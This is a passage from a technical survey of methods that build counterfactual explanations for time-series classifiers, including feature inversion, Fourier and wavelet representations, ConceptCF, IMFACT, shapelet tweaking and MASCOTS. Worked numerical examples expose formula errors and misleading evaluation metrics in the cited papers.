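The same difficulty arises in kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which maps data into a space with possibly infinitely many dimensions and keeps only the main directions of variation there. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, explain that a point in this space may have no exact preimage, meaning no input that maps to it, so early work searched for the input whose feature vector was closest. That search can be numerically unstable and depends on where it starts.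 They also prove that, for kernel spaces that contain the linear functions, different inputs have different feature vectors before the reduction, so an exact preimage of such a vector is unique. In contrast, different series can have the same mean, deviation and maximum.

Another option is to train a model to map feature vectors back to inputs, using pairs of φ(x) and x computed from recorded series. But a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the inputs that share a feature vector. In the spike example, if all eight positions of the spike are equally common, that average is a flat line at 1.5, with a deviation of 0 and a maximum of 1.5.

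A kernel smoother, which averages the inputs whose features are closest to the target, can fail in the same way. *Multi-view Kernel PCA for Time series Forecasting* (2023) describes this option alongside a learned map. Averaging works well if similar features imply similar series, but it blurs a spike that can occur anywhere in the series.

N'konzi and Klus derive a reconstruction formula that needs no separate training and reduces to ordinary PCA reconstruction when the kernel is linear. The formula relies on a mathematical property of kernel spaces, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary list of statistics.

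### Features without a useful gradient

It is easiest to find a series that matches the changed features when the features are differentiable. The mean is smooth, and so is the standard deviation, except at a constant series, where it has no gradient. The maximum has a gradient only at the largest point, so a search lowering a broad peak pushes down one point until another becomes the largest, then switches to that one. Counts of peaks or words have no usable gradient.

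Estimating the gradient numerically, by changing each point slightly and recomputing the features, may not be enough. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) tried this for HOG, a feature that summarises the directions of edges in small regions of an image. The results were poor, probably because HOG is very sensitive to noise and the objective has many local minima, points where every small change makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Feature sets for time series mix smooth statistics with thresholds and counts, so they will probably cause similar problems.

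Evolutionary algorithms use only the feature values of each candidate, not gradients. This makes them slower, but they work equally well with features that are counts, and searching with a population of candidates makes them less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

### Generating series with prescribed features

The most developed work on building series from feature values comes from forecasting, where researchers want varied test data. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) reviews feature-based methods, including generators of this kind. These generators show how much effort it takes to match feature values in practice, though they were not designed to explain classifiers.

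An early method, from 2017, evolves the values of a series directly until the series' features come close to the target. Another method from that year separates a series into trend and seasonal parts and multiplies each by a factor. The second method is much faster, but it can only produce series that are the sum of such parts.

Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019), in *GRATIS*, search over the parameters of a random process instead of over the values. In an autoregressive process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus random noise, such as 0.8 times the previous value plus noise. A mixture autoregressive model has several such rules and picks one at random for each step, which lets it produce sudden changes and other irregular behaviour. Given a target, the method works as follows:

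1. It draws a population of parameter sets at random.
2. For each set, it simulates a series and computes the features.
3. It scores each set by how close these features are to the target, then recombines and mutates the best sets to form the next generation.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, it returns the simulated series closest to the target.

A model has far fewer parameters than a long series has values, so the search is smaller. The 2017 method took about 22,000 seconds to evolve 100 series of length 100 with six target features. Kang and colleagues report that GRATIS is about 40 times faster on a similar task with twice as many features. GRATIS took 725 seconds on a laptop to generate 100 monthly series of 300 points with twelve target features.

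These timings are for easy targets. Kang and colleagues set each target feature to its median across series that the same kind of model had simulated, so the targets lay in the middle of what the model can produce. A counterfactual method may produce an unusual or impossible combination of feature values, and GRATIS would still return the closest series it found.

GRATIS also has no term for the distance to an original series. It could produce a series with the same trend strength and autocorrelation as an edited heartbeat but no recognisable heartbeat. Such a term would be easy to add, but a random process that picks a rule at each step is poorly suited to placing a particular wave 40 time points after a particular spike. A method for counterfactuals would probably do better to edit the values of x.

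### What exists for classifiers built on summary features

There appears to be no established method that edits features from large sets such as catch22 and tsfresh and returns a series with the edited values. The six families in Schlegel and Seidl's survey don't include one, and the documentation for *Catch22* in aeon, a Python toolkit for time series, lists no inverse transform. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), Ates, Aksar and colleagues noted that when explanations are based on features such as kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outlying values are, users must work out for themselves how the explanations relate to the series. Jutte and colleagues avoid this problem by using only components from which they can rebuild the original series, an approach described in the next section.

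The closest attempt uses a much simpler feature, the mean over a time window. In *Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series*, Patil, Ji and Aydin (2026) explain predictions of solar energetic particle events, bursts of high-energy protons that can damage satellites and endanger astronauts. Their data include three channels of satellite measurements, for protons above 10, 50 and 100 MeV (a unit of energy). A random forest takes the mean of each channel over windows of 6 to 360 minutes as input. They considered ROCKET features but rejected them because many series can have the same feature values, which makes recovering a series from them "ill-posed".

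One approach edits the window means with DiCE, a general-purpose counterfactual method for tables, and adds penalties for physical violations. Within each window, the mean for protons above 10 MeV should be at least that for protons above 50 MeV, which should be at least that for protons above 100 MeV. Each mean should also stay within its historical range. The ordering rule compares features with one another, so it penalizes some vectors that a range check would accept. A final step smooths the edited means with a rolling average.

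To rebuild the series, the method computes the difference between each window's edited mean and its current mean, and adds it to every point in the window. Where windows overlap, it averages the differences. This preserves the fine detail of the original but may not reproduce the edited means. For example, suppose the series is (2, 2, 2, 2), with one window covering all four points and another covering the last two, and the edit keeps the first mean at 2 but raises the second to 3. The first two points stay the same and the last two rise by 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, which gives (2, 2, 2.5, 2.5). The means are now 2.25 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 3. If the prediction flips only when the second mean exceeds 2.8, it flips for the edited features but not for the rebuilt series.

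The preimage isn't empty here, since (1, 1, 3, 3) has the required means. Window means are weighted sums of the values, so one could solve linear equations to find the series with those means that is nearest to x. But if the mean of the first two points were also a feature, and the edit kept it at 2, the mean of all four points would have to be 2.5 rather than the required 2. No reconstruction method could then produce a series with all the edited feature values.

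Patil and colleagues report that the random forest assigned every counterfactual to its intended class. However, the forest takes window means as input, and the paper describes no step that recomputes them from the rebuilt series. The perfect score therefore applies to the edited features and may not hold for the rebuilt curves that a space-weather forecaster would look at.

The other scores also compare feature vectors. The method reduced the average DTW distance from 27.9 with standard DiCE to 4.4 and raised the share of unchanged features from 97% to 99%. Changing one mean over 360 minutes counts as a single changed feature, but it shifts six hours of measurements.

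## Representations that can be inverted: frequencies, differences and named components

One way to rule out an empty preimage is to edit a representation that keeps all the information in the series. In the earlier example, no series with the same mean and maximum as the spike series (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a standard deviation below 1. But the spike series can also be stored as three parts: its mean (1.5), the largest distance of any value from the mean (3.5), and a shape, which is the series after subtracting 1.5 and dividing by 3.5. Lowering the 3.5 to 2.625 and rebuilding the series moves every value a quarter of the way to the mean. As before, this puts the series in class B, but this time only one stored part has changed.

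The maximum falls too, but the representation doesn't store it separately, so no contradiction can arise. The drawback is that this representation is longer than the series, because the shape alone has eight values, whereas a list of statistics would be a short summary.

### Wrapping the classifier

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, showed how to apply existing explanation methods to such a representation without retraining the classifier. Let M be a classifier that reads raw series, and let F be a function with an inverse, so that F⁻¹(F(x)) = x for every series x. The code of x is z = F(x). The wrapped classifier is:

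M'(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

M' turns the code z back into a series and passes that series to M, so M' and M agree on every recording. A counterfactual method can then treat M' as the classifier and z as the input. The method finds an edited code z', and F⁻¹(z') is the series to show the reader. If F is the Fourier transform, the method edits frequencies, even though M has never received a frequency as input. A gradient-based search also needs F⁻¹ to be differentiable almost everywhere.

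This construction works for classifiers that take a raw series as input. A pipeline g(φ(x)) also takes a series, so one can put F⁻¹ in front of it and search for edits to z using g(φ(F⁻¹(z))). The resulting explanation is in terms of frequencies. This doesn't invert φ, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to edit one of the pipeline's own 22 statistics.

Rezaei and Liu's definitions cover counterfactuals, but their experiments test only attribution methods, which score how much each input contributes to a prediction. They used nine of these methods on eight datasets with two networks. On FordA, which contains engine noise, the method DeepLIFT highlighted a much smaller share of the frequencies than of the time points. Setting the highlighted frequencies to zero changed a ResNet's prediction for 97% of the series, compared with 52% for the highlighted time points. Frequencies therefore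 seem the better unit for this dataset. Counterfactuals expressed in frequencies might also need fewer changes, but the experiments don't test that.

### Edited codes that belong to no series

The condition F⁻¹(F(x)) = x means that encoding any series and then decoding it returns the original series. However, decoding an edited code and encoding the result may give a different code. A code is consistent if it is the code of some series.

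One of Rezaei and Liu's representations, the min-zero space, subtracts the smallest value in a series from every entry and stores that value as an extra entry at the end. The series (2, 5, 3) becomes (0, 3, 1, 2). If a search raises the first entry to 1, the result is (1, 3, 1, 2), which decodes to (3, 5, 3). But the code of (3, 5, 3) is (0, 2, 0, 3), which differs from the original code in every entry except the first, the only one the search changed.

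The prediction still applies to a real series, because M' decodes the edited code before classifying it. Its output for (1, 3, 1, 2) is M's output for the series (3, 5, 3). This is an advantage over editing the features of a pipeline, where the new prediction may apply to no series at all. However, the edited code describes the change incorrectly, so an explanation in terms of codes should use the recomputed code.

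The count of changed entries can also mislead, because changing the stored minimum is a single edit that moves every time point. Most attribution methods gave this entry a very large score for the same reason, and Rezaei and Liu left it out of their results.

A difference representation keeps the first value of a series and replaces each later value with its change from the one before. It has no consistency problem, because any list of numbers decodes to exactly one series and each series has exactly one such list. The series (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1, 2, −2, −1, 0, 0). Raising the third entry from 1 to 1.5 gives the series (0, 0, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in which every value from the third onwards is 0.5 higher. Lowering only the peak value of 3 requires changing two entries, the fourth and fifth. Sparse edits to differences therefore suit predictions that depend on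 a lasting step, such as an appliance switching to a higher power level.

Small errors in the differences also add up along the series. Rezaei and Liu added noise worth 1% of each representation's standard deviation. On LargeKitchenAppliances, noise in the differences changed the ResNet's output about 31 times as much as noise in the raw values. On GunPoint, it changed the output less than a quarter as much as noise in the raw values, probably because hand movements are smooth, so their differences and the noise scaled to them are tiny.

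### Frequencies

The Fourier transform writes a series of n values as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and more cycles over its length. Each wave has a coefficient, a complex number that gives its height and timing. For a series of real numbers, coefficients k and n − k have the same real part and opposite imaginary parts, so an edit has to change both together.

For example, the Fourier coefficients of (0, 2, 0, 0) are 2, −2i, −2 and 2i, where i is the square root of −1. The second and fourth are a mirrored pair, and setting both to zero gives the series (0, 1, 0, 1). Setting only the second to zero gives (0.5i, 1.5, −0.5i, 0.5), which no sensor could record because it contains imaginary values. Dropping the imaginary parts leaves (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5), halfway between the original and the intended result.

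*Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Höllig, 2025) describes TSEvo, the evolutionary method from earlier comparisons, which edits copies of the original series in three ways. It copies a time segment from a series of another class, swaps the Fourier coefficients for a band of frequencies with such a series, or redraws a value at random from the range typical of those series. Each candidate carries its own type of edit, so selection also favours the types that work on the given data.

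The frequency bands widen quadratically. A heartbeat of 140 values has seven bands, with 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 coefficients. The second band holds coefficients 1 to 4, but their mirror images, coefficients 136 to 139, are in the last band. Swapping only the second band, as described, would therefore produce a complex series. If the program drops the imaginary parts, it would make only half of the intended change.

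A later version, tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.tsevo*, avoids this with a transform for real series, which stores one coefficient of each pair and fills in the other. However, it uses five bands of roughly equal width and never swaps the lowest. For a heartbeat of 140 values, the program therefore skips coefficients 0 to 13, which probably account for most of the visible shape, although a comment in the code mentions skipping only coefficient 0, the average level.

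Höllig compared the types of edit on 20 series from each of ten datasets. Frequency edits changed between 66% and 100% of the time points, while copied segments changed between 3% and 38%. Frequency edits unavoidably change many points because each wave in a Fourier transform runs through the whole series. A plausibility score based on how the classifier labels the nearest recordings was highest for frequency edits on five datasets, but never by more than 0.01. These results barely support a claim that frequency edits look more realistic. The reason to use them is that they can express a change in rhythm as one change.

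### Spectrograms

The short-time Fourier transform makes it possible to edit frequencies in only part of a series. It cuts the series into short overlapping windows and applies the Fourier transform to each, producing a spectrogram, a table with one column of coefficients per window. Because the windows overlap, neighbouring columns describe some of the same values, so editing one column can make it inconsistent with the next.

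The series (1, 1, 1) can be split into two overlapping windows, one covering the first two values and the other the last two. The Fourier coefficients of a two-value window are the sum and difference of its values, so both windows have sum 2 and difference 0. Suppose an edit raises the first window's difference to 1. The first window's values become 1.5 and 0.5, while the second's remain 1 and 1, so the middle value of the series would have to be both 0.5 and 1. Averaging the two gives the series (1.5, 0.75, 1), whose first window has sum 2.25 and difference 0.75, and whose second has sum 1.75 and difference −0.25. The edit was meant to change one coefficient by 1, but all four have changed, each by less than 1, and the edited difference is 0.75 instead of 1.

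*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) explains that, in general, inverting an inconsistent spectrogram produces a signal with a different spectrogram. Longer series have more dimensions in which a spectrogram can be inconsistent. With windows of 20 values starting every 10 time points, the spectrogram of a 140-value heartbeat has 13 windows and 260 numbers. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains that the consistent spectrograms form a subspace with as many dimensions as the signal has values, here 140. The inverse transform discards anything in the other 120 dimensions, so some edits change the spectrogram without changing the heartbeat.

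A generated spectrogram can look correct and still be very far from the spectrogram of any signal, according to *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019). Converting the edited spectrogram back into a signal and then transforming that signal again fixes this problem. *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement* (2018) uses this step to make spectrograms consistent, and a counterfactual method could do the same after each edit.

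### ConceptCF: editing named components

Most readers do not find Fourier coefficients intuitive. ConceptCF, from July 2026, instead lets a search edit components with names such as "trend" and "scale", which the researchers call concepts. A function d splits a series x into components, and a second function h must rebuild x from them exactly, so that h(d(x)) = x. Jutte and colleagues tried three decompositions.

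The first uses TSEvo's frequency bands. The second uses wavelets, short waves that each cover only part of the series. The simplest wavelet splits (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) into the averages of neighbouring pairs, (0, 0, 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the remaining detail, (0, 0, −1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). ConceptCF uses a smoother wavelet and splits the series into one coarse component and three levels of detail. Wavelets would allow local edits, but ConceptCF replaces a whole component at a time, so its edits can affect the whole series.

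The third decomposition comes from Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, who designed it to measure how much each component contributes to a prediction. It works in six steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the series, keep its slope as the trend, and subtract the trend.
2. Keep the mean of the rest as the bias, and subtract it.
3. Keep the largest remaining distance from zero as the scale, and divide by it.
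4. Filter out the slow changes with wavelets and keep them as the low-frequency component.
5. Measure how strongly the rest fluctuates around each time point, and keep this as the variance component.
6. Divide the rest by the variance component and keep the result as the high-frequency component.

The series is then trend · t + bias + scale · (low frequency + variance · high frequency), where t is time. The formula can return the original exactly because the last component contains whatever the others leave out. Almost any choice of components would satisfy h(d(x)) = x if the last were defined this way, so satisfying this condition is little evidence that the components are meaningful. Jutte and colleagues call this decomposition heuristic and describe the line between slow and rapid changes as subjective.

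The condition also does not ensure that decomposing an edited series returns the edited components. Edits to the three single numbers (trend, bias and scale) are returned correctly, because after step 2 the rest of the series has a mean and slope of zero. Replacing a sequence, however, can change other components. Suppose the scale is 2 and, at the highest point of the series, the low-frequency component contributes 0.6 before scaling and the rapid fluctuations contribute 0.4. If the replacement low-frequency component contributes 0.9 there, the peak rises from 2 to 2.6. Decomposing the new series would then give a scale of about 2.6, although the explanation lists only the low-frequency component as changed.

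### The search and an example

ConceptCF's genetic search starts from the components of the nearest unlike neighbour and always keeps its best candidates, which guarantees a valid result. In each generation, every component has a 20% chance of mutating. If the component is a single number, the program adds random noise in proportion to its spread in the training data and keeps the result within the range observed there. If it is a sequence, the program replaces all of it with one of the 50 most similar sequences from the training data, favouring the closest, because point-by-point noise would add rapid changes to a component that is supposed to be slow. There is also a 5% chance of resetting a component to its original value, which moves the search from the neighbour back towards x.

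A candidate can combine components from several recordings and may resemble none of them. ConceptCF discourages this with Multi-SpaCE's penalty for increases in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The preprint also repeats the misprint of min for max, but the printed formula could not have produced its reported scores, which are all positive.

In the preprint's main example, a network classifies five seconds of accelerometer data as "walk", and the search looks for a version the network would classify as "sit". The resulting counterfactual has a lower scale and a shifted bias. Both changes make sense, since a person who sits moves less and holds the sensor at a different angle. Each change edits a single number, so both are preserved when the features are converted to a series and back. The Fourier version shows only that low-frequency components differ. The other methods in the comparison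 also flatten parts of the signal, but a reader can't easily tell from their curves that the average level matters.

The advantage is greatest when an edit changes a single number. "The scale would have to be lower" is a complete explanation, but "the low-frequency component would have to be different" still needs a plot. Jutte and colleagues leave user tests to future work.

### How good the results are

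ConceptCF shares first place for proximity and sparsity in the comparison with five other methods. Both rankings need careful reading.

ConceptCF ties with the Wachter search on proximity, even though the Wachter search's counterfactuals are closer to the originals on four of the five datasets. On GunPoint, for instance, their average distance is 0.044, compared with 0.246 for ConceptCF. The statistical test compares the methods' averages on the five datasets, and with so few, a difference can be significant only if one method wins on all five. (The probability of that by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the next most extreme result has a probability of 6%, above the 5% limit.) The methods tie because ConceptCF wins on the accelerometer data, with 0.189 against 0.766.

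The sparsity ranking compares different units:

| Method | Unit counted | Share changed, range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptCF | Components, out of six | 0.200–0.330 |
| TSEvo | Time points | 0.237–0.589 |
| Native Guide | Subsequences | 0.348–0.366 |
| Sub-SpaCE | Subsequences | 0.405–0.475 |
| Wachter search | Time points | 1.000 |
| Glacier | Time points | 1.000 |

An edit that changes only the bias scores 1/6, or 0.167, for ConceptCF, but it would score 1.000 in the Wachter search's row because it moves every time point. The table shows that ConceptCF usually changes one or two of its own components, but it can't show that ConceptCF makes sparser edits than the other methods.

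The units also distort the comparison between ConceptCF's own decompositions. The wavelet version ranks below the other two for sparsity. But it has only four components, so its lowest possible score for a valid counterfactual is 0.25. Multiplying each score by the number of components gives a different picture:

| Dataset | Components changed, named (of six) | Components changed, wavelet (of four) |
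|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CBF | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ECG200 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GunPoint | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Counted this way, the wavelet version changes fewer components on three datasets and more on only one.

The figure for Coffee is uncertain. The preprint gives the sparsity of the named components as 0.179 in its table of decompositions and 0.262 in its comparison with other methods, although all the other figures for this version match. With 28 test series and six components each, the two values correspond to 30 and 44 changed components, so both are possible. TSEvo scores 0.237 on Coffee, so ConceptCF has the better sparsity only if 0.179 is correct. The text credits ConceptCF with the best sparsity on every dataset, with only TSEvo comparable on GunPoint, which fits 0.179 better.

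ConceptCF ranks second for plausibility, behind Glacier, which generates its series with the same autoencoder that supplies the score.

### Components that come from the recording

ConceptCF uses the same list of components for every series, whereas empirical mode decomposition derives them from each series. This method draws one curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, subtracts their average, and repeats this until only the fastest oscillation remains. It then removes that oscillation, called a mode, from the series and repeats the process on the rest until only a slow trend is left. Adding up the modes and the trend returns the original series.

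*IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses these modes to build counterfactuals. It decomposes x and its nearest unlike neighbour, then replaces x's modes one after another with the neighbour's until the prediction flips. It always keeps x's slow trend, so even replacing every mode does not produce the neighbour, and the method has no guarantee like ConceptCF's.

In tests with 50 series each from FaultDetectionA (machine vibrations) and FruitFlies (wing beats), IMFACT flipped every prediction. On the vibrations, its counterfactuals had an average L2 distance of 18.9 from the original series, compared with 8.8 for Glacier, which also flipped every prediction. IMFACT took less than half a second per series on both datasets. In a separate comparison of IMFACT's settings, every version changed at least 99.9% of the time points.

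The best order for replacing the modes is unsettled. The abstract recommends starting with the modes whose variance differs most between the classes, but in the experiments this strategy was the slowest and produced the counterfactuals furthest from the originals.

Matching modes between series is a more serious difficulty. The third mode of one vibration signal may contain the oscillation that appears in the second mode of another, and two series may have different numbers of modes. IMFACT fills in missing modes with zeros, so replacing a mode can delete an oscillation. Because the decomposition depends on each series' peaks and troughs, decomposing the finished counterfactual may also give different modes from the ones IMFACT combined.

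*Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) rejects this decomposition for industrial signals with sudden jumps, because the decomposition's modes cannot represent them. It instead uses levels, peaks, scale, and low and high frequencies as components, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. A counterfactual search could edit the same components, because a formula rebuilds the signal from them. A single edit could then move a machine's signal from one level to another, without combining waves to form the jump.

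## Shapelet distances and symbolic patterns: computing the edit back into the series

No formula can rebuild a series from its shapelet distances and pattern counts, because they discard too much information. A shapelet distance of 0.3, for example, means that the series contains something similar to the shapelet, but doesn't give its position or the rest of the series. However, computing the feature also identifies the window it came from, so a method can edit that window just enough to change the feature and leave the rest of the series unchanged. Changing one feature this way is easy, but the edited values usually affect other features too.

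### Moving a segment towards a shapelet

Karlsson and colleagues built an early method of this kind, time series tweaking, in 2018. It explains a random shapelet forest, an ensemble of decision trees that test the series against shapelets. Each test checks whether the closest match to a shapelet lies within a threshold θ, using L2 distance without rescaling the windows. The results determine a path to a leaf, which holds the tree's vote. To change the vote, the method picks a path that ends in the target class and edits the series to meet each test condition on that path in turn.

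Suppose a test requires a match within θ = 1 of the shapelet (0, 2, 0), and the closest match in the series is (0, 5, 0), at a distance of 3. The segments exactly 1 away from the shapelet form a sphere around it, and any of them would pass. The method chooses the one nearest to the current match, which lies on the straight line between the match and the shapelet:

s' = s + θ · (m − s) / ‖m − s‖

Here s is the shapelet, m is the match and ‖m − s‖ is the distance between them. The result is (0, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 3, 0), so the peak falls from 5 to 3. This L2 change of 2 is the smallest that works for this segment, because the match starts 3 away from the shapelet and has to end within 1 of it.

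The preprint has s − m where it should have m − s. That formula would move the segment past the shapelet to (0, 1, 0), which also passes the test but is a change of 4. The journal version, *Locally and globally explainable time series tweaking* (Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues, 2019), repeats the formula, but its diagram shows the correct move. The shapelet there is (1, 0), the match is (1.5, 1) and the edited segment is (1.22, 0.45). The printed formula would give (0.78, −0.45), so the error is probably only in the formula.

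The method moves the segment past the threshold, to a distance from the shapelet of θ − ε if the test requires a match and θ + ε if it forbids one. The main experiments use ε = 1, which Karlsson and colleagues describe as a relatively small change. But ε is a fixed distance, so whether it is small depends on θ. If θ = 0.4 and the test requires a match, the formula moves the segment through the shapelet and 0.6 out the other side. The test still fails because 0.6 is greater than 0.4.

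### Removing a match

Some tests require that no window of the series lie within distance θ of the shapelet. One edit may not be enough, because several windows can be that close. The method pushes the closest window away from the shapelet until its distance is just above θ, searches the edited series again, and repeats until no window is within θ.

For example, the series (0, 2.5, 0, 0, 1.6, 0) has two peaks within a distance of 1 of the shapelet (0, 2, 0). The closest match is the peak of 1.6. It is below the shapelet's peak of 2, so the method lowers it to just under 1. The other peak is above 2, so the method raises it to just over 3. Both edits move a peak more than 1 away from the shapelet, but a reader who saw one peak shrink and the other grow would struggle to guess that.

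A later edit can also undo an earlier one. Suppose a later test on the path from the first example requires that the series have no match within 1 of a second shapelet, (0, 2.5, 0). The original peak of 5 passed this test, but the first edit lowered the peak to 3, which is only 0.5 from the second shapelet. The second edit therefore raises the peak to just over 3.5, which is more than 1.5 from the first shapelet, so the series fails the first test again. A peak of 1.4 would have passed both tests, but the method handles them in order and doesn't return to the first.

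Karlsson and colleagues tried two ways of handling such conflicts. The reversible version lets later edits overwrite earlier ones, as in this example. The irreversible version locks each edited segment, so later edits have to use other parts of the series. Locking can leave a later test unsatisfied. In the example, the peak would stay at 3 and the second test would fail. The edits may then not change even the vote of the tree they were designed for.

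Changing one tree's vote may not change the forest's prediction either, and finding the smallest edit that does is NP-hard. The method therefore builds a candidate series for every path that ends in the target class, across all 100 trees. It then runs the whole forest on the candidates and returns the closest one that the forest assigns to the target class. Conflicting edits can invalidate a candidate, but this check prevents the method from returning it.

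Running the forest takes longer than editing a series, so the reversible version sorts the candidates by distance and stops at the first one that succeeds. On the two-class datasets, this reduced the average time per series from 25.7 to 3.6 seconds. The locked version took 6.9 seconds. It can't sort the candidates this way, but because its edits never cancel out, it can abandon a candidate as soon as its distance exceeds the best so far.

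### How small the tweaks are

The comparison covers 26 datasets with two classes and 20 with more.

| | Reversible | Locked | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance, two classes | 2.31 | 2.53 | 8.96 |
| Share of time points changed, two classes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| L2 distance, more classes | 3.09 | 3.17 | 6.53 |
| Share of time points changed, more classes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

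A few datasets account for much of the difference in distance. On Earthquakes, the nearest neighbour in the target class is 30.1 away from the original on average, compared with 2.3 for the reversible tweaks. On Coffee, the distances are 1.9 and 1.1. The neighbour is closer than either kind of tweak on two of the 26 two-class datasets, including Wine, where it is 0.17 away, compared with 0.51 and 0.93 for the tweaks. The value of ε may explain the result on Wine, since a margin of 1 is about six times the distance to the neighbour.

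The tweaks are less sparse than one might expect from local edits. They change about half of the time points, because a shapelet can be as long as the whole series and an edit usually moves every point in the matched segment.

In a separate test of ε on the two-class datasets, the reversible version's average distance was 1.78 with ε = 0.1, 1.89 with ε = 1 and 3.94 with ε = 5. The locked version changed the fewest time points with ε = 1. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that when ε is smaller, more segments have to move before the forest's prediction changes.

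The papers report distance, sparsity and speed, but not how often tweaking succeeds. If no candidate changes the prediction, the algorithm returns the original series, which would count as a distance of zero if the averages included it. The Python library wildboar still offers counterfactuals for shapelet forests. In the examples in its *Explainability* guide, the function returns a success flag with each series, and the user discards the failures.

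In one published example, an abnormal heartbeat from ECG200 has a main spike with low amplitude, which can be a sign of fluid around the heart. Tweaking deepens the dip right after the spike, and the forest then labels the heartbeat normal. A cardiologist could name this change, but the method has no term for plausibility and does not guarantee such a result.

The journal version adds a method for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common class among the k closest training series. It groups the training data into clusters of about k series and replaces x with the nearest cluster centre at which the target class has a majority. With k = 1, this is the nearest neighbour in the target class. The average distance between the original and its replacement generally increased with k. A larger k also averages more recordings, which can blur features that occur at different times.

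### Turning windows into words

Tweaking only works for shapelet forests. MASCOTS, the method by Płudowski and colleagues, can explain any classifier because it doesn't edit the classifier's own features. It describes the series in short symbolic words and edits those. The encoding has four steps:

1. Slide a window along the series. The program uses several window lengths, from 8 points up to the largest power of two that fits.
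2. Standardise each window by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ.
3. Cut the window into two or four equal segments and average the values in each.
4. Replace each average with a symbol: "low" below −0.43, "high" above 0.43 and "medium" in between. These limits divide a normal distribution into equal thirds.

For example, the window (6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.12. Its four standardised averages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so its word is high, medium, medium, low. The program counts how often each word occurs in each channel, and these counts form a table that any tabular classifier can use.

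The symbols are relative to the window, so a large wave and a barely visible ripple can produce the same word. Dividing all eight values by 100, for example, would not change the word. A reader who takes "high" to mean a high voltage may misunderstand the explanation.

Some words match no window. For example, standardised values average zero, so four segments can't all be high. MASCOTS avoids the obvious cases by choosing only words that occur in the training data, but a word that is possible in one window may still be impossible in another.

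### Choosing which word to replace

To find out which words matter, MASCOTS trains its surrogate, a small neural network that imitates the classifier, on these word counts. It then applies SHAP, a method that compares the surrogate's output for one series with its average output and divides the difference among the features. A positive score for "abnormal" means that the count of that word pushed the output towards "abnormal". The search repeats these steps:

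1. Encode the current series and compute the SHAP scores.
2. Among the words in the series, find the one with the highest score for the current class.
3. Choose as its replacement the word with the lowest value of the score for the current class plus λ times the difference between the two words. The penalty λ favours similar words.
4. Pick one occurrence of the first word at random and shift its segments to turn it into the second.
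5. Run the original classifier on the edited series. Stop if the prediction has changed or after 20 swaps.

The third step may choose the wrong word. Suppose each occurrence of a word adds 2 to the surrogate's score for "abnormal", the training series contain it 1.5 times on average, and this heartbeat doesn't contain it. Measured against the average, the word's SHAP score is 2 × (0 − 1.5) = −3. The score is low because the word is absent, so inserting it would make the surrogate more confident in "abnormal". The published algorithm requires the first word to be present in the series but doesn't exclude absent words like this one as replacements.

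### Shifting the segments

To change a segment's symbol, MASCOTS adds the same amount to all its values. If x̄ is the segment's standardised average and q is the centre of the target bin, the shift should be:

(q − x̄) · σ

The bin centres are −0.97 for low, 0 for medium and 0.97 for high. Changing the word in the example to high, high, medium, low requires shifting only the second segment. Its standardised average is 0, so the shift is 0.97 × 2.12, or about 2.1, which raises the segment from 3 to 5.1. Encoding the new window gives the intended word.

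Both the preprint and the conference version print the shift as (q − x̄)σ + μ. The shift is the difference between two levels, so the mean μ cancels out and should not be added. Adding it would be right only in a formula for the segment's new level. In the example, the printed formula would raise the segment by 5.1, to 8.1, making it the highest part of the window.

Adding a constant to a segment keeps its fine detail, so there is no need to choose among the many windows that share a word. However, it creates a jump at each end of the segment unless the neighbouring segments move by the same amount. In the example, the step down after the second segment grows from 0 to 2.1.

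### Words that don't survive the round trip

Even with the correct formula, a swap may not produce the intended word, because the program standardises the edited window again. Suppose a window has four flat segments and the word low, low, low, high. MASCOTS chooses medium, medium, medium, low as the replacement and moves each segment to the centre of its new bin. The levels below are measured from the original mean, in units of the original standard deviation.

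| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended symbol | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Level after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Level after standardising again | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Symbol in the finished series | High | High | High | Low |

The edited window has a mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Relative to these, the first three segments are high.

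No other choice of levels would help, because a window with flat segments can't have this word:

1. After standardising, the four averages add up to zero. The three medium ones are at most 0.43 each, so the low one is at least −1.29.
2. The squares of the four averages therefore add up to at most 3 × 0.43² + 1.29², which is about 2.2.
3. A standardised window has a variance of 1. If its segments are flat, the four squares must add up to 4.

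A window can have this word only if at least 44% of its variance comes from fluctuations within the segments. Since MASCOTS preserves these fluctuations, whether a swap works depends on details of the window that the word leaves out.

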